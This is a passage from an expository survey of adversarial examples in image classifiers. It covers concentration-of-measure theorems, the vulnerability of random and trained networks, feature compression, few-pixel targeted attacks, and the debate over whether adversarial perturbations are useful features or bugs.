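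The result applies to regions of any shape. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a half sphere gains the least area when widened by a fixed distance (the isoperimetric inequality). So if a class covers at most half the sphere, at most 0.3 per cent of the sphere is inside that class and more than 0.06 from its boundary. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey thumbnail by 8/255 changes the image by about 6 per cent of its length. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's weights, layers or training.

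### Errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a dataset to test this geometry in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point in 500-dimensional space, on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

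They then attacked it with gradient steps, moving the point back to its own sphere after each step so that its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the team repeated the experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

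Their theorem links the distance to the error rate. Suppose a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form a round cap about one pole. But nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the area has to reach almost that far. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

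$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 0.10. Doubling it requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs and measured them at several points during training. Wherever the error rate was high enough to estimate, the distance was close to the limit.

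If a network makes errors often enough to measure on this dataset, typical inputs must be close to an error. But errors are avoidable here. A rule that checks whether the input's length exceeds 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere. A network whose hidden units square their inputs also learned to make no errors when it trained on an unlimited supply of points.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, based on distances. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and about 1.64 if one is on each. Linking every pair within a distance slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. A nearest-neighbour rule fails because an outer point is closer to the inner points than to the other outer points.

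### Classes spread over the space of images

Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, not on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube. Take any classifier that assigns class $c$ at most half the cube, and an $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$. A random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within the budget with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

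$U_c$ is the class's maximum density. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly over the whole cube, 2 if they are spread evenly over half of it, and larger if they cluster more tightly.

Changing each value in a thumbnail by at most 8/255 moves the image a distance of at most $\epsilon = 1.74$. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, the formula implies that at most about one image in a billion is safe from changes up to this size. Such changes are small, since two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart.

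The guarantee is much weaker in the $L_\infty$ norm. With the same two classes and a budget of 8/255, the sharpest form of the theorem guarantees adversarial examples or errors for only 6.3 per cent of images. This figure is almost exact when the class depends only on whether an image's first value is above 0.5. A classifier that checks that value is vulnerable only when the value lies within 8/255 of 0.5, which happens for 6.3 per cent of the images.

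The guarantee depends on $U_c$. Suppose that in every image of some class, 31 of the 3,072 values fall in the darker half of the range. The class then occupies at most $1/2^{31}$ of the cube's volume, so $U_c$ is at least 2.1 billion and the theorem no longer gives an $L_2$ guarantee at a distance of 1.74. Real classes are confined to a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values.

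*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes, as Shafahi and colleagues describe it, that a generative model produces each image from a vector of random Gaussian numbers. The images don't need to be spread out over the cube, because the vectors themselves concentrate much as points on a sphere do. If a classifier divides the vectors into two equal halves, about 99.9 per cent of all the vectors are in the second half or within a distance of 3 of it. That distance is short compared with the length of a typical vector of 500 numbers, which is about 22. When the generator is smooth, a small change to the vector changes the image only a little, so most generated images have a near neighbour with a different label. The distance to that neighbour depends on how smooth the generator is. The result applies to photographs only to the extent that such a generator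 reproduces them.

### How far real images meet these assumptions

The main objection to these theorems is that real images occupy very little of the input space. If any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that chooses the class of the nearest possible image withstands every change smaller than $r$, in any number of dimensions. Pal and colleagues use such clustering to argue that robust classifiers can exist. Shafahi and colleagues accept that tightly clustered classes can escape their bounds. They mention that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" can also escape them, although an attacker could then push images into that category.

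In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) add an objection. A network assigns a label to every point of the cube, and most of those points look like static. The natural images of a class might be a tiny group deep inside the region with that label, so nearly all of the region could be close to its boundary even if no natural image is.

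Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of image size from the effect of training by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of copies. They proved that this leaves the limit on robustness unchanged in relative terms: if every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples at a distance $\epsilon$, every classifier of digits twice as wide has them at $2\epsilon$, and vice versa. Adversarially trained networks followed this scaling, but undefended ones became far more vulnerable as the digits grew, so training must cause the added vulnerability. This supports the similar conclusion from Simon-Gabriel's enlarged photographs.

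The variety of the images seems to matter more than their size. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 values and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, but networks that classified the photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the photographs being less tightly clustered. That's plausible, but CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn, and comparing two datasets can't tell the two explanations apart.

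Mahloujifar and colleagues have tried to measure concentration on real data, and Gilmer and colleagues made a simple measurement of this kind on MNIST. They looked for a set that contains about 1 per cent of the digits and is as far as possible from the rest. Cutting off the extreme end of the direction in which digits vary most gave a set at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7 per cent of the digits, and its errors were at an average distance of only 1.3. No real classifier makes exactly the errors in the constructed set, but the set proves that an error rate near 1 per cent doesn't by itself force errors to be as close as the network's were.

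They made another cut along a direction in which digits hardly vary. The region it separated contained only 0.01 per cent of the digits, but its average distance from them was just 0.084. Errors can therefore be both very rare and very close to ordinary data if the boundary faces a direction in which the data barely vary, as Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries do.

### Networks with random weights

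Several theorems show that networks are vulnerable even before training, when their weights are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reviews this work. Daniely and Shacham proved the result for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. For an input $x$ with $n$ values and length $\lVert x\rVert$, following the gradient leads to a change of about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, that flips the label. For a thumbnail, $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ is 1.8 per cent of $\lVert x\rVert$. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a single gradient step can be enough, and other researchers later removed the restriction on layer widths.

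Convolutional networks are harder to analyse because they reuse the same random weights at every position in the image, so the weights at different positions are not independent. Daniely and Mehalel proved in February 2026 that a single gradient step of constant length flips the label of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. If most of the $n$ input values are not close to zero, the length of the image grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so a constant step is a shrinking fraction of that length.

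Their proof has three parts. The network's score, whose sign determines which of two classes it outputs, is probably no larger than some constant $a$. The length of the score's input gradient is probably at least some constant $C$. And within a distance of $2a/C$ of the image, the gradient probably changes by no more than $C/3$. With $a = 1$ and $C = 2$, for example, the attacker can move a distance of 1 against the gradient, and the slope stays at 4/3 or steeper. The score falls by at least 4/3 from a starting value of at most 1, so it changes sign. (The argument in this form uses many tiny steps; the full proof covers a single step.)

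The hardest part is showing that the gradient stays nearly constant. Daniely and Mehalel do this by splitting the input into separate frequencies, which a convolutional layer processes independently, and proving that a random layer doesn't stretch any of them by more than a constant factor. The theorem assumes that image positions wrap around at the edges, that the number of layers is fixed, and that layers don't widen much. The activation function must also be smooth, which rules out ReLU but not smooth versions of it. The constants depend on the architecture, so the theorem doesn't give the step size for a particular photograph.

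For random weights, a distance of order $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{n}$ is about as small as possible. In a linear model, the distance from the image to the boundary is the size of the score $w \cdot x$ divided by the length of $w$. If each weight is a standard normal number, the score is typically about $\lVert x\rVert$ and the length of $w$ is about $\sqrt{n}$, so the distance is about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved that for linear classifiers, the advantage of adversarial changes over random noise is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

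The implications for a trained network are less clear. A random network doesn't recognise anything, so its labels are arbitrary and flipping one isn't an error in the usual sense. Its score is small because most contributions cancel. Training makes the weights depend on the images, which can raise the correct class's score further above the others and move the decision boundary away from the images. Also, "most" in the 2026 paper's title refers to random draws of the weights, and a trained network is not a typical draw.

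The theorems establish that the network is vulnerable before training, so vulnerability doesn't have to be learned. Cross-entropy on ordinary images doesn't directly penalise it. We need experiments and theorems about training to determine whether training removes the vulnerability, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse.

### Training that ends at a fragile network

In one of the experiments with spheres, training made a robust network fragile. Gilmer and colleagues took the network with squaring units and set its weights by hand so that it classified every point on both spheres correctly. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors as long as each coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. They then trained it in the ordinary way. The average cross-entropy on test points fell, but within 1,000 steps some coefficients left that range and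 the attack could find errors.

Higher confidence on typical points lowers the cross-entropy loss, and a typical point mixes all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low largely cancel. When such a network was trained from scratch on a million points, most of its coefficients ended up outside the range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 of 500), but it still made no errors on 20 million test points.

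Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient descent can lead to a two-layer ReLU network that small input changes fool, even though a robust two-layer network exists for the same data. According to Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, the proof relies on conditions that hold at the solution training converges to. It also requires the training images to be nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits how many there can be.

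A simpler case with a linear rule gives an idea of how this can happen. Take 100 training images with 10,000 values each. Suppose that each image $x_i$ has a length of 100, that all of them are exactly perpendicular, and that their labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. Gradient descent on a linear classifier leads to weights proportional to the sum of the images, each multiplied by its label:

$$s(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\frac{x_i \cdot x}{10000}$$

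This network gives every training image a score equal to its label. To fool it, an attacker takes an image labelled 1, subtracts 1 per cent of every training image labelled 1 and adds 1 per cent of every one labelled −1. Each of the 100 contributions moves the score by only −0.01, but together they move it by −1, which brings the image to the boundary. The contributions are perpendicular and each has length 1, so the whole change has length only 10. In Goodfellow's linear argument, small effects add up over pixels, and here they also add up over training images.

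A two-layer ReLU network can avoid this by using one hidden unit per image, with a threshold:

$$s(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2\,x_i \cdot x}{10000} - 1\right)$$

The network with thresholds gives the training images the same scores as before. But a unit stays at zero until the input contains half of its image, so 1 per cent of each image has no effect on the units that were off. No change shorter than 50 can switch a unit on or off, so the network withstands changes up to five times as large as the one that defeats the linear rule. With 2,500 training images instead of 100, the linear rule would fail at a distance of 2, while the network with thresholds would still withstand any change shorter than 50.

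Frei and colleagues extended the proof for trained networks from single images to clusters, although Gao and colleagues point out that the cluster centres must still be nearly perpendicular. Photographs fit this assumption poorly because many share backgrounds, lighting and parts of objects. The theorems therefore prove that ordinary training can produce a fragile network when a robust one is available, as an explanation based on training requires. They don't prove that this happens with photographs.

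### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compare networks with a rule that labels each input according to the nearest correct example. In their basic case, there are $n$ training images, each in its own class and made up of $n$ random normal values. Any two images are about $\sqrt{2n}$ apart, so the nearest-example rule tolerates changes up to about half that distance, or 71 for $n = 10{,}000$. A linear network that gives each image a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for all others tolerates only a change whose size doesn't grow with $n$, so it is less robust by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$.

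The reason is that a class's weights must be perpendicular to every other class's image to give it a score of 0. With 9,999 other images in 10,000 dimensions, only one direction is left. The class's own image has a length of about 100, but its component along that direction is typically about 1. The attacker only has to change this component and a similarly small one for the target class. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, an idea *Trust but Verify* (2019) had proposed in more general terms. Gao and colleagues also prove the same gap for two classes with $2^n$ images in total.

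Every linear network that meets the $n$ exact conditions has the same weakness, however it was trained, so these proofs don't analyse training. All the layers of a linear network multiply out to $n$ weights per class, and the conditions fix all of those weights. Non-linear networks can tolerate larger changes. Random images with 10,000 values are nearly perpendicular, so a network with one thresholded unit per image, as in the example above, would tolerate changes of almost 50.

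Gao and colleagues give a more general argument for non-linear networks. It starts from the straight line between an image and the nearest image of another class. This line makes an angle $\theta$ with the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. Moving along the line changes the difference at a rate equal to the gradient's length times $\cos\theta$, while following the gradient changes it at a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere and $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, an attacker who follows the gradient can produce the same change in a tenth of the distance.

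This is close to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Their weakly regularised classifier of 3s and 7s had an angle of about 83 degrees, with a cosine of 0.12. Gao and colleagues emphasise the angle of the gradient rather than its size, but the two are connected. If the difference between two scores has to change by 2 between images that are 10 apart, a gradient that points straight along the line between them must have a length of 0.2, but one with a cosine of 0.1 must have a length of 2. A network that separates the classes using a direction in which they barely differ must therefore have large gradients, which may explain why ordinary training produces them.

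The paper tests the two-class theorem with trained linear networks that have 12 inputs. Of 50 training runs, 20 reached perfect accuracy on the training data, and in 18 of these the weights pointed nearly in the predicted direction. On average, those 18 networks tolerated 36 per cent of the change that the nearest-example rule tolerates, close to the predicted 33 per cent. This average excludes the other two runs, in which the weights pointed in a different direction. In a separate set of ten runs, one such exception tolerated 78 per cent where the theorem predicted 7 per cent, so perfect accuracy on the training data didn't guarantee a fragile network. Twelve inputs are too few to test how the gap grows with $n$.

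The abstract also reports a good match for ImageNet networks. Still, "root cause" in the title claims more than the theorems prove, and the same team has published a student abstract under a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* gives the idea some independent support. It concludes that structure that makes a network easy to compress can create a few highly sensitive directions for attackers to exploit.

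### Reaching a chosen class by changing a few inputs

Most of these results concern attacks that accept any wrong label, but Shamir and colleagues explain why an attacker can reach any chosen class by changing only about as many inputs as there are classes. A linear network with $m$ classes has $m$ outputs, so an attacker who varies $m$ inputs has $m$ equations in $m$ unknowns, which almost always have a solution.

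A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the attacker has to solve the equations step by step. Suppose the attacker wants the network to read a 7 as a 3. The attacker gradually blends the 7 into any image of a real 3 and records the path the network's outputs follow. The attacker then returns to the original 7 and changes only the chosen pixels so that the outputs follow the same path. Each time a ReLU switches on or off, the equations change and the attacker solves the new ones. The number of changed pixels doesn't grow, because every step uses the same pixels. When the outputs reach the end of the path, the altered 7 produces exactly the same outputs as the 3.

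With exactly $m$ inputs, the attack can get stuck at a switching point, where the equations on each side send it back to the other. One additional input usually lets it get past. Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with 95.72 per cent accuracy. Changing ten pixels was not enough, but changing 11 could make the network classify a 7 as any other digit, using the same 11 pixels each time. Many of the randomised attempts failed before one succeeded. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a theorem for changes to a few inputs, but under it the attacker can't choose the class. When two classes each fill half the cube, the attacker must be able to change about 136 of 3,072 values for the theorem to guarantee an error on 99 per cent of images.

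The argument needs to change only a few pixels because it allows them to take any value. Suppose one output has to fall by 3 and another has to rise by 3. If brightening pixel A by 1 raises these outputs by 1 and 2, and brightening pixel B by 1 raises them by 2 and 1, the only solution is to raise A by 3 and lower B by 3. Neither change is possible if pixels must stay between 0 and 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest spreading the change over more pixels. They also note that the argument doesn't work for the $L_2$ norm, in which repeated changes to the same pixels add up. The argument explains why a few inputs offer so much control over the output, but not why changes too faint to see are enough to control it.

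### What is unavoidable and what comes from training

Each of these results has a condition under which the vulnerability disappears.

| Result | Where it holds | What would avoid the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Any classifier of the two spheres that makes some errors | A classifier with no errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any classifier, if classes are spread widely over the cube | Tightly clustered classes |
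| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Any classifier of images from a smooth generator | Images that no such generator produces |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Most convolutional networks with random weights | Training that moves the boundary away |
| Vardi, Yehudai and Ohad Shamir | Trained two-layer ReLU networks, nearly perpendicular images | Choosing the robust network that exists |
| Gao and colleagues | Linear networks that fit the data exactly | A suitable non-linear network |
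| Shamir and colleagues | Piecewise linear networks with unlimited input values | Limits on the input values |

Only the theorems of Shafahi's and Fawzi's groups show that adversarial examples are unavoidable even for a classifier that is perfect on ordinary data, and both depend on how the data are distributed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on photographs, their undefended Swin-B network misclassified every image, but an adversarially trained one still classified 56 per cent correctly. Surviving AutoAttack doesn't prove that those images are safe from every attack. But a theorem about all classifiers applies to both networks, so unless much stronger attacks exist, it can't explain why the undefended one fails on every image, and most of that failure must come from the kind of classifier that ordinary training selects.

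## Experiments on patterns that predict the label but break under small changes

Ordinary training often produces a classifier that small changes can fool, even when a more robust one exists. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this happens because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, just as an animal's ears and tail do. The training loss measures how well the network predicts labels, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over the faint patterns. If a small change can reverse one of these patterns, an attacker can use that pattern to change the network's answer while the picture looks the same to a person.

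On this account, the faint patterns the network learns are really in the data, because they also predict the labels of new photographs. Tanay and Griffin instead suggest that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

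$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The left side is the correlation between the feature and the label. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a feature that always equals the label. A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

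Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those within the perturbation budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

In this framework, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features, where feature $f$ has weight $w_f$. The simplest training loss is the negative average of the label $y$ times this sum, so each feature lowers the loss by $w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$, whether or not it is robust. Adversarial training instead uses the highest loss that any perturbation in $\Delta(x)$ can cause, which penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

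For a linear feature, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out the second condition exactly. If $f(x) = a\cdot x/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$ over the data, then under an $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{s}$$

A linear feature is therefore fragile when its weights are large compared with how much it varies from image to image.

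### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a distribution in which fragile features help predict the label. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further inputs is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the mean is 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, much smaller than the standard deviation of 1.

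The average of the weak inputs has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. The attacker in the table below may change every input by $2\eta$, or 0.06.

| | Strong input | One weak input | Average of all weak inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.95 |
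| Accuracy | 95% | 51.2% | 99.87% |
| Accuracy under attack | 95% | 48.8% | 0.13% |

The average of the weak inputs predicts the label better than the strong input does, until an attacker reverses it by shifting each weak input's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the other class.

Using both kinds of input doesn't protect the classifier from attack. The most accurate classifier adds up the evidence from each input, measured in log-odds. The strong input contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.9, and the weak inputs together typically contribute 18. An attack changes the 18 to −18, which outweighs the 2.9 from the strong input.

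Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, which is $19\delta$ here. For example, suppose the ordinary error rate is 1 per cent. The strong input contradicts the label in 5 per cent of ordinary cases, so the classifier can follow it in at most a fifth of them. An attack creates the same conflict between the strong input and the weak ones whenever the strong input is right, which is 95 per cent of the time. The classifier still follows the strong input in at most a fifth of these cases, so its robust accuracy is at most 19 per cent.

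More training data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for this distribution fails under small changes. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, with a slightly larger $\eta$, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99 per cent accuracy and under 1 per cent robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the classifier relies on the strong input instead, and both accuracies are 95 per cent.

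The attack works as Goodfellow described, with many small changes adding up to a large one. The toy distribution also shows why a classifier gives weight to weak inputs, since each one improves accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

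### Rebuilding images from what a robust network uses

Deep networks have no explicit list of features to delete, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3/255 per color value when spread evenly over an image.

For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 gradient steps. The aim was to make the robust network's activations in its second-to-last layer match those for $x$:

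$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

They gave the result the label of $x$. Patterns that the robust network ignores should remain as they were in the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the new label. The team then trained a new network on the rebuilt images, with no adversarial step, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they rebuilt the images with an undefended network instead of the robust one.

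| Training of the tested network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the undefended network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

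Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4 to 48 per cent. The control rules out the rebuilding process as the cause. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps or with Carlini and Wagner's objective, lowered the figure by no more than two points. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that rebuilt the images. Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce a completely vulnerable network on every dataset.

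The new network is still much less robust than the one used as the filter, partly because the rebuilt images differ from real ones. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained this way scored 77 per cent on its own training images, 62 per cent on new rebuilt images and 48 per cent on ordinary test images. The robustness also originated in adversarial training, because that training determined which patterns the filter kept.

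### Learning from images with the wrong label

In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept the fragile patterns but made the visible content misleading. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50, ran a targeted attack on every training image using 100 gradient steps within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and labelled each altered image with the attack's target. A picture of a dog, altered so slightly that it still looks like the same dog, might be labelled "cat".

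In one version of the experiment, they gave each image a random target, and in the other, they gave all images of a class the next class on the list, so the target for every dog was "frog". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on unaltered, correctly labelled test images.

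| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10 per cent of the time. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that always answers "dog" would score 58 per cent if the test images have the same proportions. But "dog" is not the most common label in either relabelled training set, so training on them would not obviously lead a network to always give that answer.

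The new network labelled 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly, so the perturbations in its training images must contain something that also occurs in real images of the target class. If the perturbations were meaningless noise that happened to fool the first network, the new network could still have learned to connect the noise with the assigned labels, but this would not have helped on the test set, because ordinary photographs do not contain that noise. The visible content could not have helped either. Each training image was labelled with the class after its true one, so a network that learned from the visible dogs would call every dog in the test set a frog.

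The toy distribution behaves the same way. Suppose an attacker shifts the weak inputs by 0.06 towards the other class, leaves the strong input alone and swaps the label. In the new data, the weak inputs match the label, while the strong input points to the wrong class 95 per cent of the time. The best classifier for these data keeps the weak inputs' old weights and reverses the sign of the strong input's weight. On the original data, the weak inputs add 18 to the score for the right class and the strong input usually subtracts 2.9, so the classifier is right about 99.4 per cent of the time.

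Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the CIFAR-10 network predicted the shifted labels, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on 16.2 per cent of test images and the correct labels on 43.7 per cent. When the perturbations were made by attacking a robust network instead, the new network matched the shifted labels on 65.5 per cent of test images and the correct ones on 5.8 per cent. Small attacks rarely change a robust network's predictions, so those perturbations contained little that predicted the target class.

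These results are evidence against overfitting as the general cause, because a pattern that exists only by accident in the training images would not help on the test set. They also suggest another interpretation of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, that it leans towards a direction along which the data barely vary but which predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this case for two classes with normally distributed inputs. When the inputs are independent, the best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance.

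Suppose input A has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a variance of 1. Input B has a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 and a variance of 0.0025. A linear classifier with weights of 1 for A and 40 for B is 98.7 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent using A alone. But a small change in B has a large effect on the classifier's output, so the decision boundary is only 0.125 from the average example of each class.

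Their theorem on robust training says that it acts as if the variances were larger, replacing each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 10$, B's variance becomes 0.117 and its weight drops from 40 to 0.85, while A's weight falls only to 0.84. The boundary moves out to a distance of 0.77, and accuracy drops to 86 per cent. B is non-robust only because the attacker's budget treats a change of 0.1 in either input as equally small, although that is two standard deviations for B and a tenth of one for A. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon: people choose the distance measure, and the data have a different one.

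### Nakkiran's adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which contains six comments on the paper and replies from its authors. Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, building adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. In this debate, a "bug" is a quirk of one trained network that has no counterpart in the data.

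Nakkiran reasoned that an ordinary attack on a dog picture with the target "plane" might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid such hints, he trained ten more networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, that differed from the attacked network $f$ only in their random starting weights. His attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

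where $t$ is the target and $y$ the true class. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer and the other keeps the ten other networks on the right one. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the $L_\infty$ budget was 8/255.

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
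| Retrained network, accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Retrained network, accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows repeat the relabelling experiment with the next class as the label. The new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations and relied on the visible objects instead. So an attacker can fool a network without using patterns that help on real images, at the same perturbation budget and nearly as reliably. However, his loss not only removes hints of the target class but also rewards patterns that the other ten networks associate with the true class, and these patterns may have pushed the new network further towards the shifted labels.

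Even with the ordinary attack, Nakkiran's retrained network classified images by the visible objects more often than by the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. With an $L_2$ budget, the correct labels were slightly ahead, by 33.2 to 27.3 per cent. How strongly a network relies on the fragile patterns therefore depends on the attack and the training details.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which adversarial examples arise even though no direction in the data is fragile. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the images have the wrong label. Pixel values are near −1 or 1, so a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, it failed on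 almost every test image after a change of 0.01. To fit the mislabelled images, the network had to change its output sharply over very short distances.

### Whether the relabelled images leak the first network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

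Wallace also ran a digit classifier on pictures of clothing, so that a dress, for example, was labelled "8". A new network trained only on clothing with these labels then classified 91 per cent of real digits correctly. He concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

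A linear classifier's adversarial perturbations all point along its weights, so a set of relabelled adversarial examples contains a copy of the whole classifier, whatever it has learned. Wallace's smallest example shows that this can include memorised labels with no real pattern behind them. He gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to memorise them, and trained another on the first network's adversarial errors. The new network recovered 23 of the 32 original labels.

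Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their hypothesis is that features transfer from one network to another. If the perturbations contained only features that don't generalise, the new network could learn only those and would do badly on the test set. They add that a deep network, unlike a linear one, has far too much capacity for a set of labelled examples to determine it. Nakkiran's examples support this point, because his labels are just as consistent with the first network's answers as those from an ordinary attack, yet the network retrained on them recovers almost nothing of the first network.

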